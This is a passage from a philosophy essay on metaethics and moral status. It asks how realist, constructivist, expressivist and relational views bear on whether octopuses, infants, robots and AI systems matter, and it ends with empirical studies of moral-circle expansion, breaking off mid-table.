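3. The interests of other people cannot explain why it is wrong.
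4. So it is wrong because of what it does to the bird, which therefore has moral status.
5. But a bird is not a person, so a being need not be a person to have moral status.

A realist who accepts the second step thinks she is reporting a fact, while an expressivist who accepts it thinks she is expressing opposition to the beating. Either can follow the rest of the argument, or reject the third step if she agrees with Kant about cruelty to animals.

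Salinger (2023), in *Expressivism and moral independence*, explains why expressivism leaves questions about moral status open. Salinger suggests that, for an expressivist, moral questions are about what to blame people for. One such question is whether to blame people for boiling octopuses, and the claim that moral judgements are attitudes does not rule out either answer.

But someone's moral opinions can still depend on her metaethics. Jeremy Fantl argued in 2006 that violent interference is justified only to prevent something objectively wrong. Suppose a diner agrees with Fantl and then decides that nothing is objectively wrong. She may conclude that she would not be justified in wrestling the cook away from the pot, even though she still thinks the octopus matters. Salinger points out that Fantl's principle is itself a moral claim, so an expressivist can reject it on moral grounds.

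Moral criticism can also target realism. Melis Erdur argues that looking for a stance-independent ground for morality is a *moral* mistake. In *Melis Erdur's Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, Blanchard (2019) objects to Erdur's framework but agrees that we can criticise metaethical theories on moral grounds.

### Where a view limits the answer

Error theory limits the answer most, because it implies that nothing has moral status.

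Constructivists may also have to restrict moral status, depending on whose standpoint they think determines moral truth. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin doubt that metaethics has no effect on ethics, partly because some constructivists base morality on a contract between agents. Such a contract seems at first to create no direct obligations to beings that cannot deliberate. Some contractualists reply that people would refuse any agreement that left their children or severely impaired relatives unprotected. But philosophers disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about whether this would protect these children and relatives for their own sake or only for the sake of the people who love them.

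Street's Humean constructivism raises a different problem. The same encyclopedia describes the reasons that come with full moral status as impartial, meaning that every moral agent has them, including any intelligent Martians. But Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula may have no reason to spare anyone. If moral status must give *every* agent a reason, perhaps not even human adults have it on her view. She could reply that a being has moral status relative to a standpoint. She could then say that octopuses matter from our standpoint, but she would give up some of what people usually mean by "moral status".

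For naturalists, the limits of moral status depend on which natural property they choose. Boyd's cluster of human goods, for example, does not obviously cover an octopus. Non-naturalists and expressivists face fewer limits because their metaethics leaves largely open which features matter, so they have to defend the importance of suffering with moral arguments.

### Three senses of intrinsic value

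Environmental ethicists often say that nature has intrinsic value, and some think only a realist can say this. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin reply that "intrinsic value" can mean three things.

- **Non-instrumental value** does not depend on producing something else of value. A student might value his rare records because they attract attention, which is instrumental, or he might value them for their own sake.
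- **Value that rests on intrinsic properties** depends only on what a thing is like in itself. Moore used "intrinsic value" in this sense. A perfect copy of a Van Gogh has the same intrinsic properties as the original, so if the original is worth more for its own sake, its extra value must rest on something else, namely who painted it.
- **Objective value** does not depend on anyone who values the thing.

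An octopus could have value in the first sense without having it in the second. Someone might value it for its own sake because it is the last of its species, but being the last depends on what has happened to other octopuses. If they value it because it can suffer, the value depends on what the octopus itself is like.

Schwenkenbecher and Rubin argue that constructivists and expressivists can accept the first two kinds of value. For an expressivist, judging that a forest has non-instrumental value may just mean valuing it non-instrumentally, or accepting norms that require people to do so. For a constructivist, it may mean believing that one would accept such norms if one's beliefs and values were in reflective equilibrium. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin set error theory aside and do not discuss relativism separately, but similar reasoning supports the last two rows below.

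| View | Non-instrumental value | Value resting on intrinsic properties | Objective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Constructivism | Possible | Possible | Probably not |
| Expressivism | Possible | Possible | Possible, as a moral claim |
| Relativism | Relative to a framework | Relative to a framework | Usually not |
| Error theory | No | No | No |

The expressivist's answer about objective value relies on reading "it would matter even if nobody cared" as a moral claim, as quasi-realists do. Ingram (2015), in *I Can't Relax! You're Driving Me Quasi!*, observes that robust realists and quasi-realists can both accept mind-independent moral properties. But robust realists regard this commitment as metaphysical, whereas quasi-realists say it can only be moral. A robust realist will therefore think that "possible" means less in the expressivist's row than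 in her own.

Schwenkenbecher and Rubin think environmental ethicists need only the first kind of value, because it is enough to support direct obligations to protect nature. Insisting on the second kind could even hinder them. Some people want to protect a forest because humans have never tampered with it, which is a fact about its history, not its intrinsic properties.

Moral status in DeGrazia and Millum's sense requires more than non-instrumental value. A curator may value a Van Gogh for its own sake and feel obliged to preserve it, but not for the *painting's* sake, because nothing can go well or badly for a painting. Someone who thinks an octopus has moral status must care about what happens to it from its own point of view. Expressivists and constructivists can account for this kind of concern as easily as they account for valuing records or forests.

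### Judging worlds where nobody cares

Constructivists need to explain why octopuses would still matter if nobody valued them. If moral truth depends on what people would accept after reflection, octopuses might not seem to matter in a world where people would remain indifferent to them even after reflecting.

One reply uses our own standard to judge that world. Let E(w) stand for the norms that people in a possible world w would accept in reflective equilibrium, and let @ stand for the actual world. A constructivist can then choose between two rules:

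- **Shifting standard:** octopuses matter in w if and only if E(w) requires people in w to value them.
- **Fixed standard:** octopuses matter in w if and only if E(@) requires people in w to value them.

In the indifferent world, octopuses do not matter on the shifting standard, but they do on the fixed standard, provided that the norms we would accept require people to value octopuses whether or not anyone does. Similarly, if people had used the word "metre" for half the present length, a two-metre door would still have been two metres high, because we describe its height using our own metre.

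The fixed standard gives the answer most people want, but it does not make the octopus's value independent of us. People in the indifferent world could fix the standard by *their* attitudes and conclude that octopuses do not matter here. Each side would be right by its own standard, just as two communities can use different units. We could also be wrong about ourselves. If we would stop caring about octopuses after ideal reflection, on this view they do not matter in any world, including ours. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin therefore accept that constructivists may have to do without objective value, but they do not think this should worry environmental ethicists.

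### Arruda's argument for naturalist realism

Philosophers more often use moral disagreement against realism than in support of it. Arruda (2019), in *Why Moral Status Matters for Metaethics*, uses disagreement about moral status to defend naturalist realism against quasi-realism. Her argument has roughly this form:

1. A metaethical view should be able to explain moral status without assuming that its own metaethical claims are true, for instance that there are mind-independent facts about moral status.
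2. Its explanation should also be consistent with people's persistent disagreement about what constitutes moral status.
3. Naturalist realism meets both requirements.
4. Quasi-realism does not meet the second.
5. So moral status gives us a reason to prefer naturalist realism to quasi-realism.

The first requirement does not clearly favour either side. DeGrazia and Millum's analysis involves only interests, obligations and what the obligations rest on, so a quasi-realist can accept it as readily as a naturalist.

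The argument therefore depends on the fourth step. One way to support it is to ask how people who disagree about moral status can be talking about the same thing. A naturalist can compare them to early chemists, who had rival theories about water but were all talking about the same substance. But if one person's claims about moral status express respect for rational agents and another's express sympathy for anything that suffers, they may seem to be expressing different attitudes instead of disagreeing.

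A quasi-realist can reply that the two people are answering the same practical question, whether to blame the cook for boiling the octopus. One blames him and the other does not. Salinger notes that Gibbard's case for expressivism relied on disagreements of this sort, in which two people accept the same descriptive facts but disagree about what is rational. Expressivism was designed to explain such disagreements, so it can probably explain this one.

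The reply needs further explanation when people agree about whom to protect but disagree about why. Suppose two people oppose killing human adults, one because adults are rational and the other because they are sentient. Gibbard can say they have different plans for other possible beings, such as a rational creature that feels nothing. Even if their plans agreed in every possible case, a quasi-realist could use Berker's suggestion that a "because" claim gives the basis of an attitude.

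People can also be sure that someone has moral status without knowing why. *A Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status* defends the view that people with profound intellectual disabilities have the same moral status as anyone else. Its authors admit that they have no fully satisfying account of what grounds this status, and that the best account they know implies that their view is false. A naturalist can compare them to someone who recognises water but does not know its chemical composition. A quasi-realist can say that they firmly oppose treating these people as inferior but have not settled on a general policy that explains their opposition. The naturalist's description may fit better, since the authors seem to be looking for an explanation rather than deciding on a policy, but the quasi-realist's is at least consistent with their uncertainty.

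The third step is also open to question, because Moral Twin Earth suggests that naturalists have trouble with disagreement too. Elliott and Isserow argue in *Moral Kombat* that disagreement between communities creates no special problem for analytic naturalism. Even if they are right, that only gives naturalists an answer of their own. To favour naturalism, Arruda must also show that the quasi-realist's answer fails, and the persistence of disagreement does not seem enough to show this.

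### Could we do without the phrase?

Sachs (2011), in *The Status of Moral Status*, argues that philosophers should stop using the phrase "moral status". He asks whether it helps with "marginal cases", philosophers' term for beings whose moral standing is in dispute, such as embryos and people with severe cognitive impairments. He considers three interpretations of the phrase and concludes that on each of them we could say the same thing more clearly without it.

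On the first interpretation, saying that a being has moral status only summarises claims about its interests and our obligations to it, and adds no further fact about it. If someone asks why we should not boil an octopus, and we answer that it has moral status, we have repeated that we have obligations to it without explaining why.

On the second interpretation, moral status is a further fact. The octopus can suffer, this gives it moral status, and its moral status gives us a reason not to boil it. But it is unclear what the middle step adds. If we tell the second cook that the octopus has moral status because it can feel agony, he can ask why he should believe that.

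Sachs also offers an expressivist interpretation. On one version, someone who says that octopuses have moral status expresses a resolve to take their interests into account. She could be more precise by saying which treatment she opposes, since someone may oppose boiling octopuses alive but not killing them painlessly.

DeGrazia and Millum reply that the phrase "moral status" is convenient and captures the general idea that a being matters regardless of its usefulness to others. They also reject replacing it with talk of rights, because they think some sentient animals have moral status but no rights. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* adds that the phrase can play an explanatory role by connecting a being's non-moral capacities with its moral properties.

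The phrase's convenience is compatible with Sachs's main point, since a shorthand can be useful without adding information. The explanatory reply goes further. The word "citizen" connects several ways of becoming a citizen with several consequences, such as being able to vote and hold a passport. With three routes to citizenship and four consequences, a lawyer who uses the word needs seven rules, three for who is a citizen and four for what citizens may do. Without the word, she would need twelve, one for each pairing of a route with a consequence. "Citizen" can be useful in this way even if being a citizen is nothing more than satisfying the rules.

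But this works only if all citizens have the same entitlements, and moral status is less uniform. DeGrazia and Millum think that persons have rights that protect them from being sacrificed for the greater good, that animals with some awareness of themselves over time have weaker rights, and that sentient animals without self-awareness have none. On their account, we could know that an octopus has moral status without knowing whether we may kill it painlessly to save several people. We would also need to know more about its mental life and which of its features matter morally.

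Following Sachs's advice to give up the phrase "moral status" would not end the metaethical dispute. A philosopher could instead tell the second cook that the octopus's agony is a reason not to boil it, but realists, constructivists and expressivists would still disagree about what that claim means.

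## Who counts if agents or relationships set the boundary

Contractualists hold that moral rules are those that rational agents would agree on under suitable conditions. In Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if somebody looking for principles that everyone could live by could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Some beings cannot look for or reject principles, including octopuses, newborn babies, and people with cognitive impairments so severe that they will never understand what a principle is. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* lists the treatment of animals and of cognitively limited human beings among the topics on which critics find Scanlon's view implausible.

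Other constructivists face the same problem. If morality comes from beings who can reason and agree, everyone else seems to be unprotected, or protected only as somebody's child or pet.

### Trustees

Scanlon thinks we can wrong a being only if it makes sense to justify ourselves to it. Elmore (2021), in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, takes this to require that the being do more than act for reasons. A dog that barks at an intruder has a reason to bark, but it cannot ask whether the reason is a good one, so it makes no sense to offer it a justification.

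Scanlon intends contractualism to cover only what we owe to one another, and he thinks animals' pain gives us reasons that fall outside it. In a passage that Parfit quotes, he writes that "failing to respond to this reason is a moral fault". Because he is a realist about reasons, he can say that an octopus's agony counts against boiling it whether or not any contract covers octopuses. Korsgaard and Street cannot give this answer because they reject realism about reasons.

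Elmore objects that Scanlon's solution puts dogs in the same general category as the Grand Canyon. Both give us "impersonal" reasons, which do not depend on our owing them anything. Scanlon also thinks that nobody can reasonably reject a principle merely because it lets people ignore something of impersonal value. A diner could reject a principle that forbade *her* to rescue an octopus from the pot, but not one that allowed other people to boil it. The cook would still be morally at fault in Scanlon's broader sense, but he would not have wronged the octopus.

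Scanlon also describes a way to include animals in the contract itself. A trustee could consider proposed principles on an octopus's behalf and reject any that allowed cooks to boil it alive. Scanlon thinks contractualists could consistently accept this, but he does not adopt it for animals. According to Elmore, one reason is that trustees for animals would object only to pain, which already counts morally, so appointing them would make little practical difference. The other is that Scanlon thinks human beings have a significantly different status, even when they cannot reason. Infants will normally learn to reason, and he thinks being born to human parents is a strong reason to give someone a trustee even if she never learns to.

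Matthew Talbert, who argues in *Contractualism and our duties to nonhuman animals* that Scanlon's theory can accommodate duties to animals, thinks this amounts to favouring our own species. A woman with a severe impairment and a chimpanzee might have similar mental abilities, yet only she would get a trustee, because her parents were human. Talbert also points out that Scanlon's test depends on what people *could* reasonably reject if they thought carefully enough, not on their actual objections, so even a thoughtless adult has a kind of imaginary trustee. If we can supply the reasoning for him, it is hard to see why we cannot supply it for an octopus.

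Talbert's argument is persuasive, but it leaves open how we decide who gets a trustee. Someone could speak for a painting and object to a principle that allowed vandals to slash it. We would appoint a trustee for the octopus and not for the painting because the octopus has interests and we think those interests matter. But then the octopus has a trustee because it has moral status, so having a trustee doesn't explain that status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, utilitarians similarly say that torturing an animal is wrong because the animal suffers, not because a trustee could object, and that we should explain the wrongness of torturing people in the same way.

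Contractualists can answer that people are accountable to one another in a way they cannot be to animals, so there is a kind of wrong that only people can suffer. This may be a good reason to leave octopuses out of the contract. But nobody can justify herself to a newborn baby either, so accountability does not explain why babies should be included.

### Protection through the people who care

Some contractualists try to include babies by appealing to the people who love them. Carruthers, in *The Animals Issue*, imagines rational agents who want rules that keep the peace and that people can follow without brainwashing. The agents may not rely on moral beliefs, because the contract is supposed to produce moral truths. But they know that people care about their infants and ageing relatives as deeply as about anything. If the law protected these relatives only as it protects property, the state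 could use babies in painful experiments and compensate their parents. Parents would resist violently and band together with others. Carruthers concludes that the agents should give moral standing to every human being.

Carruthers denies that the argument from attachment extends to animals, though he assumes that most of them are conscious and can suffer. People in some places do not keep pets, and those who do are rarely as attached to them as to their children. Even if they were, the argument would leave out species that are hard to love. Animal activists sometimes resort to violence too, but Carruthers says they act on moral beliefs, which have no bearing on the contract.

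Some traditional societies have allowed parents to abandon deformed infants, and some Inuit groups are said to have left frail old people to die in the snow. Carruthers answers that religious beliefs made these practices stable, and that people close to starvation were withdrawing help rather than killing. The reply is fair, but it also suggests that attachment to relatives does not always lead people to insist on protecting them. If babies have moral standing only because their parents would fight for them, there is no such reason to grant them standing in a society where parents would not.

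It is still doubtful whether such an argument protects babies for their own sake. Banning flag-burning to prevent riots would not show that flags matter for their own sake. Carruthers replies that the contract gives babies the same basic rights as adults, even though the reasons for including them are indirect. He could add that adults also owe their standing to the contract. But adults have standing because they are parties to the contract, while babies have it because of other people's feelings. A drug that made everyone indifferent to babies would remove Carruthers's reason for giving them standing, but it would not affect the standing of adults.

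Carruthers's treatment of animals is closer to Kant's. In his main example, Astrid leaves the solar system in a rocket with only a cat for company, and out of boredom she uses the cat as a dartboard. Nobody will ever find out, and she will never meet another human being. Carruthers still thinks she acts wrongly, because the act shows she is cruel. He thinks that cruelty is a bad trait because cruel people are likely to violate the rights of human beings, and that we may judge acts by the traits they show even when no person is at risk.

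Carruthers accepts that this makes the wrongness of hurting animals depend partly on culture. Children in Western countries learn kindness partly by being taught to be gentle with pets, so cruelty to animals and cruelty to people tend to go together there. He thinks a cook who slowly strangled a dog to improve the taste of the meat would not be displaying cruelty in a society that kept the two apart. Most people would find this hard to accept, because the dog suffers just as much in either society.

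Carruthers says that a kind person helps an animal for the animal's sake, but has a duty to be kind only because of the effects on human beings. This account describes the person's motives correctly but does not give the animal moral status. In *Précis of fellow creatures*, Korsgaard makes a further objection to Kant's version of the view. She argues that if animals are enough like us that we can be cruel to them, then whatever is wrong with cruelty to people is also wrong with cruelty to animals.

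### Korsgaard on animals

Korsgaard thinks a Kantian can do better than Kant. Her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018) argues roughly as follows.

1. Whatever is good is good *for* someone, and whatever is important is important *to* someone. Korsgaard calls such value "tethered".
2. An organism's function is to survive and reproduce, and whatever helps it to function well is good for it, much as sharpness is good for a knife.
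3. Unlike a knife, an animal is conscious. It finds some things attractive and others threatening, and acts accordingly, so what is good for it becomes something that it pursues.
4. When a human being makes a rational choice, she treats what is good for her as *absolutely* good, meaning good from everyone's point of view. She expects others not to interfere without an important reason, and even to help if she needs it.
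5. She makes this claim simply as a creature for whom things can be good or bad.
6. Other animals are also creatures for whom things can be good or bad.
7. So she must treat their good as absolutely good too, and treat them as ends in themselves.

Korsgaard uses the idea of tethered value to reject the claim that human beings are simply more important than other animals. If someone says that a cook's dinner is more important than an octopus's life, she can ask, "More important to whom?" The dinner is more important to the cook, and the octopus's life is more important to the octopus, but there is no neutral point of view from which to rank the two. She also denies that an animal's life is worse than ours because it lacks music and science, since these are not good for a creature that cannot appreciate them.

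Kant thought that moral duties to others come from laws that rational beings make for one another. Korsgaard accepts that animals cannot help make these laws but argues that the laws can still protect them, just as the law protects children, who cannot vote. In her view, people regard themselves as ends in themselves in two senses. They claim the authority to make moral laws, and they claim that their own good is worth pursuing. Animals share only the basis of the second claim, which is having a good of their own, but Korsgaard thinks this is enough to give us duties to them.

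Her view also covers babies and people with severe impairments, as long as they are sentient, without relying on their relatives' feelings. She adds that an infant is the same kind of being as an adult, since it is a human being at an early stage of life. She thinks people should not eat animals, even from humane farms, or use them in experiments. In *Fellow Creatures*, a review of her book, Bernstein notes that her view would also cover a machine if it turned out to experience the world as good or bad for it.

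### Good from whose point of view?

Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, finds an ambiguity in step 4. If an octopus breaks into a fisherman's trap to eat the crabs, the fisherman can see that this makes sense for a hungry octopus and that he would do the same in its position. In that sense, the octopus's meal is also good from his point of view. But it does not follow that he has any reason to let the octopus have the crabs. Rational choice may commit people to thinking that others could see the point of what they do, but Korsgaard's argument requires it to commit them to a shared good that everyone has reason to promote.

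She counts something good for one creature as part of the shared good only if it is not bad for another, which would exclude stolen crabs. This limits what the shared good could contain, but she still has to show that rational agents must recognise such a good at all.

Korsgaard's own use of tethered value makes this harder. As Bernstein explains her view, human beings could be absolutely important only if human welfare were part of the good of every creature that has a good, including mountain goats, which is hardly plausible. But an octopus's welfare does not seem to be part of a goat's good either. Korsgaard could answer that only rational beings have to recognise absolute goods, because only they make rational choices. But the fisherman is rational, and the octopus's welfare seems no more a part of his good than of the goat's.

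Street questions an earlier assumption in Korsgaard's argument, that anyone who values things must value herself. She imagines an intelligent alien who lives like a worker ant, caring a great deal about her queen and colony but regarding her own life as useful only for serving them. If such a creature is possible, valuing things does not commit an agent to regarding herself as an end in herself, so Korsgaard cannot use that commitment to show that everyone else has value.

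Godfrey-Smith mentions a possible reply from a 2011 paper by Korsgaard. She argued that what people value in themselves is their "animal self", the part of them for which things can be naturally good or bad, and that this commits them to valuing it in every animal. He doubts that ordinary choices involve any such commitment. A woman who takes an aspirin wants her headache to stop, and that wish doesn't seem to include a view about animals in general.

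These objections suggest that Korsgaard's conclusion goes further than constructivism allows. If she says that every agent must respect an octopus's good, critics can ask her own question, "Important to whom?" A realist could answer that the octopus's good matters whether or not anyone recognises it. Korsgaard cannot say this, so she has to show that every agent's own standpoint commits them to respecting that good. Her argument for the value of humanity has a similar gap, and replacing humanity with sentience does not seem to close it.

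### If duties to animals depend on what we value

A Humean constructivist such as Street can agree that all value is tethered, meaning that anything good must be good for someone, but deny that every agent must value animals. On her view, a person has duties to animals only if they follow from what that person already values. Street's Caligula, who coherently values torture, is extremely unlikely to exist, but people who do not care about octopuses are common, and some of them may be quite consistent.

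A Humean can respond to someone like this in several ways. If he dislikes suffering in general but assumes that octopuses feel nothing, she can show him evidence that they feel pain. If he already knows that they do, she can ask whether his other opinions commit him to caring about it. She can also try to change what he values. Someone who takes up diving and spends months watching octopuses may come to care about them, though on Street's view this would give him a *new* reason rather than show him one he had all along. Finally, she can appeal to his other interests, for example by pointing out that protecting octopuses helps preserve the ecosystem he fishes in, but this argument gives him no reason to protect an octopus for its own sake.

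If someone remains indifferent to octopuses, the Humean can oppose him as she would oppose Caligula, but without claiming that he is mistaken. A society in which everyone is consistently indifferent is a larger difficulty, because nobody there would have any reason to spare an octopus. Babies are safer, because nearly everyone cares about some babies and can be asked what makes other people's babies different. But if a stranger's values really gave him no reason to care about a particular baby, a Humean would have to accept that too.

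### Status from relationships

Other philosophers base moral status on relationships. A mother has reasons to protect her own child that strangers do not have, and belonging to a larger group may create similar reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals by Robert Nozick, Eva Kittay, Bonnie Steinbock, Elizabeth Anderson and Margaret Gilbert. Most of these proposals also treat sophisticated mental abilities as enough for high status, so relationships matter mainly for those who lack such abilities.

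| Proposal | Relationship | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Belonging to the same species | Gives human beings no reason to protect an ape's infant |
| Kittay | Being someone's child | Unclear why this should give strangers a reason |
| Steinbock | Being someone's child raises the status of a conscious being | A conscious animal with similar abilities has lower status |
| Anderson | Belonging to human society and being able to adjust to people who can adjust in return | A rat might have rights against people who love rats but not against anyone else |
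| Gilbert | People's actual joint commitment to recognise certain rights | The rights could cover very few beings or almost any, depending on whom people choose to include |

The main objection to these proposals is that moral status should give *every* agent a reason. Suppose an intelligent Martian lands on Earth and finds an abandoned human baby. The Martian is not a relative, a member of the same species or a party to any human agreement, yet it surely has a reason not to kill the baby. If only human beings had such a reason, the baby would have a claim only on them, as a lender has a claim only on his borrowers. Relational philosophers could accept this and say that they are explaining special duties rather than moral status. That would make their accounts more plausible, but it would not explain why the Martian has a reason not to kill the baby.

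Elmore tries to keep relationships central while answering this objection. He thinks that someone who kicks her dog wrongs it partly because she betrays the trust and affection between them. But pigs seem at least as intelligent as dogs, and people could have kept pigs as companions and eaten dogs instead. He therefore adds that the *capacity* for relationships, together with the abilities that make it possible, creates duties for everyone. This would explain why the Martian should not harm the baby. But a pig that has never met a friendly person has this capacity too, so the pig's own abilities explain its status, and the relationship explains only an owner's special duties. Elmore's view also gives little basis for the moral status of octopuses if they cannot form such relationships, though he allows that sentience might be enough by itself.

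Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum combine the two ideas differently. They argue that when a baby takes turns smiling with a parent who is bringing her up to reason, she is already exercising an incomplete form of reasoning, much as someone learning the piano by pressing a few keys is already playing in an incomplete way. The baby needs the parent to do this, but the ability is her own, just as a squash player's ability is her own although she needs an opponent. Her status can therefore give reasons to everyone, including the Martian. They extend this to many people who will never reason fully, but not to dogs, which can flourish without reasoning. Their account explains why a baby might have higher status than a dog with similar abilities, but it does not establish that the baby has *full* status.

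### Robots as others

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have applied relational ideas to robots, arguing that moral standing arises from how we encounter and live with others. Coeckelbergh argued in 2010 that a robot's moral standing should not depend on proof that it has an inner property such as consciousness, because we have no direct access to its mind. He looks instead at how robots appear to people and what part they play in people's lives. Gunkel draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that we have to respond to another being before we know what it is.

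The relational view describes well how people come to care about animals, since few dog owners investigate what a dog can feel before growing attached to it. It is less convincing as an account of who matters. Suppose a family loves and lives with one of two identical robots, while the other sits in a warehouse. If neither can feel anything, the family's attachment gives us reasons not to smash their robot, but seemingly only for the family's sake. If both can suffer, the one in the warehouse seems to matter just as much.

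A relational philosopher can reply that the relationship need not be affection. Anyone who walks into the warehouse encounters the second robot and has to decide how to treat it. That would give every agent who could affect the robot a reason to consider it. However, people also encounter objects such as toasters, and they may be charmed by a toy that feels nothing while ignoring an octopus in agony. To criticise these reactions, the philosopher needs a standard independent of them, and whether a being can suffer is an obvious candidate.

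Relational accounts can be realist, since a realist could say that relationships create duties whatever anyone thinks about them. But if social practice is what makes a robot matter, the robot's moral status depends on people, much as a diamond's price does.

### Is the status of AI a discovery or a decision?

The essay *Against asking if AIs are conscious* argues that there is no fact to discover about whether an AI system is a moral patient, meaning a being with moral status. It begins with doubts about the concept of consciousness, which people developed to understand one another. Suppose a people with legs but no arms had a single word that could mean either "leg" or "limb". If they met someone with arms, they might ask whether arms counted, but the meaning of their word would not settle the answer. The essay suggests that the meaning of "conscious" may also leave it unsettled whether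 the word applies to large language models, whose workings resemble ours much less than a bat's do.

The moral part of the argument assumes that realism is false. Nobody has settled opinions on every purely moral question. Someone who did could still discover what she would think of a particular system if she knew all the facts about it. But learning about a very unfamiliar mind might lead a real person to form new concepts and moral opinions that were not implicit in her old ones. On this view, if she then judged that the system mattered, she would be partly deciding that it did.

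This conclusion fits Street's view well, because on that view a person's values may not settle some questions. But it does not follow from rejecting realism. Korsgaard would say that any machine for which things can be good or bad has a claim on us, whatever we decide. A quasi-realist who opposes all suffering can say that a system that suffered would matter even if everyone decided it did not. An error theorist would say that the system has no moral status and that no one can give it any.

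Realists reply that people can decide how to treat an AI system, but not whether it matters. *The stakes of AI moral status* says that AI systems could realistically have moral status in the near future, and it treats whether they do as a real question that we might get wrong. If it is, even a unanimous decision to ignore a suffering system would be a mistake. Realists can allow that some cases have no determinate answer without accepting that this is true of all cases.

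The two sides would disagree most sharply about a system that did not ask for consideration. Suppose engineers build an AI that has good and bad experiences but wants only to be useful and tells people to disregard its interests. Like Street's antlike alien, it might have no reason, from its own standpoint, to value itself. For a Humean, whether we have reason to care about its experiences would then depend on *our* values. A realist can say that the system may be wrong about its own importance, like a person brought up to believe that she is worthless.

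Realism does not give us a way to find out who is right. The facts still matter if we treat the question as partly a decision, because an anti-realist who cares about suffering needs to know whether the system suffers. She would have good reason to distrust the system's testimony if a company that profits from its work had trained it to say that its interests do not matter.

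## Has the widening of moral concern been a discovery?

If people can discover who matters, rather than decide it, history should contain examples, and realists think it contains several. In 1750 slavery was lawful in much of the world and hardly any women could vote. Every country has since outlawed slavery, women can vote almost everywhere that men can, and many countries punish cruelty to animals. These changes look like corrections of mistakes, which suggests that there were facts about who matters for people to get wrong.

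John Newton, an English sailor, captained slave ships until 1754 and published an attack on the slave trade in 1788. He thought his earlier opinion had been wrong, not just a taste he had outgrown. The argument from moral progress starts from cases like his.

1. The abolition of slavery, the recognition of women's equality and growing concern for animals were improvements in people's moral beliefs, not just changes.
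2. Beliefs improve in this way only by coming closer to the truth.
3. The truth about slavery did not depend on what people accepted, because most people once accepted slavery.
4. So some moral truths are stance-independent.

The conclusion goes further than step 3, because many constructivists would say that the truth about slavery depended on what people would have accepted after ideal reflection. Expressivists reject step 2, because they think someone who calls a change an improvement is endorsing the new attitude.

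Newton's sense of having corrected a mistake does not settle the matter either, because a man who stops caring about foreigners may also see his old concern as a sentimental mistake. Realists therefore need evidence that moral opinion has changed in a way that only discovery explains well.

### Huemer's convergence argument

Peter Singer described the overall pattern in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). According to *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), he held that altruism had spread from family and tribe to nation and race and was starting to reach all human beings. He thought reason drove this expansion. A hunter who wants more meat than his neighbours has to give them a reason they could accept, and they could not accept "because I am me". If he says that he is hungry, he has to admit that their hunger counts too, and it becomes harder to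 explain why a stranger's hunger does not.

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) uses this kind of history to argue for realism. He defines liberalism broadly as treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Past societies were much less liberal. Aristotle thought that capturing slaves could be a just form of hunting. In the Book of Exodus, a master who beats a slave goes unpunished if the slave gets up after a day or two. Traditional religious law prescribed death for adultery, which is now grounds for divorce.

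Huemer thinks three features of the change rule out chance. Opinions on slavery, war, torture, women's suffrage and many other issues moved towards one coherent outlook. They kept moving in the same direction for centuries, and in nearly every society.

He argues that debunkers cannot explain this. Natural selection is too slow, since explicit racism was respectable in the United States until the 1960s and did not decline because racists had fewer children. Culture can change quickly, but we would still need to know why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Abraham Lincoln freed slaves partly to help win a war, which does not explain why other countries abolished slavery. Industrialisation may have made slavery less profitable, but this would not explain why people also turned against torture.

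Huemer's own explanation is that people can grasp some moral truths by reason, as they grasp truths of mathematics, though emotion and upbringing often mislead them. Some people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and recognise slightly more of these truths. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but would not extend it to atheists. Such reformers tend to argue well and hold influential positions, so they shift their society's moral views a little, and the next generation of reformers starts from there.

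This explains how progress could happen even if genes and culture determine most moral opinions. But the same process could occur without any moral truth. If people feel some sympathy for others and dislike being caught in inconsistencies, reformers who point out inconsistencies will win some arguments, and opinion will move in small steps towards a more coherent and sympathetic outlook. Huemer accepts that injustice has no physical effects. He says injustice can still explain abolition, because we could have predicted abolition from slavery's injustice and general regularities about how people come to recognise injustice. But we could have made the same prediction from people's sympathy and their dislike of inconsistency.

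Some of his evidence is also about behaviour rather than belief. Murder in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, but people may kill less because the police are more likely to catch them.

### Where people draw the boundary now

Huemer's argument would be stronger if people were also coming to agree about who matters. In *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) asked Americans to place 30 entities, from relatives to plants, in one of four zones of moral concern. An entity in the inner circle scored 3 and one outside the moral boundary scored 0, so totals could run from 0 to 90. The 117 participants in the first study averaged 44, and the highest and lowest scores were 67 points apart.

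Family and friends came first, followed by other human groups, highly sentient animals, the environment, less sentient animals, plants and finally villains. The environment ranked above some animals, so participants were not simply ranking things by their capacity to suffer. Chinese participants in the four studies of *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* also placed family and close friends at the centre and people such as murderers outside.

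The scale measures how much concern people have, not how accurate that concern is. To score 90, someone would have to give villains and plants the same concern as close family, and few people would regard this as the end point of moral progress.

Political differences have attracted the most attention. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) asked 131 people to divide a fixed number of "moral units" among 16 groups, from immediate family to all things in existence. More conservative participants gave a larger share to human beings (r = 0.32). When another 263 people could give as many units as they liked, the correlation fell to 0.14, so politics accounted for about 2% of the variation. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in the total they gave to humans or to non-humans.

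People later shared a chart from this research online as proof that liberals care more about strangers than about their own families. Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues tested that claim in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026), using a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, four earlier samples totalling 3,201 people and a new sample of 899. All ideological groups showed the most concern for those closest to them. Dolan's *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (2026) quotes Law as saying that liberals showed more concern for distant targets, but the differences were modest, often 1 to 3% of the variance.

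Age makes a much larger difference when people have to choose between humans and animals. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks et al. (2021) told 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults that two boats were sinking and that they could save only one.

| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
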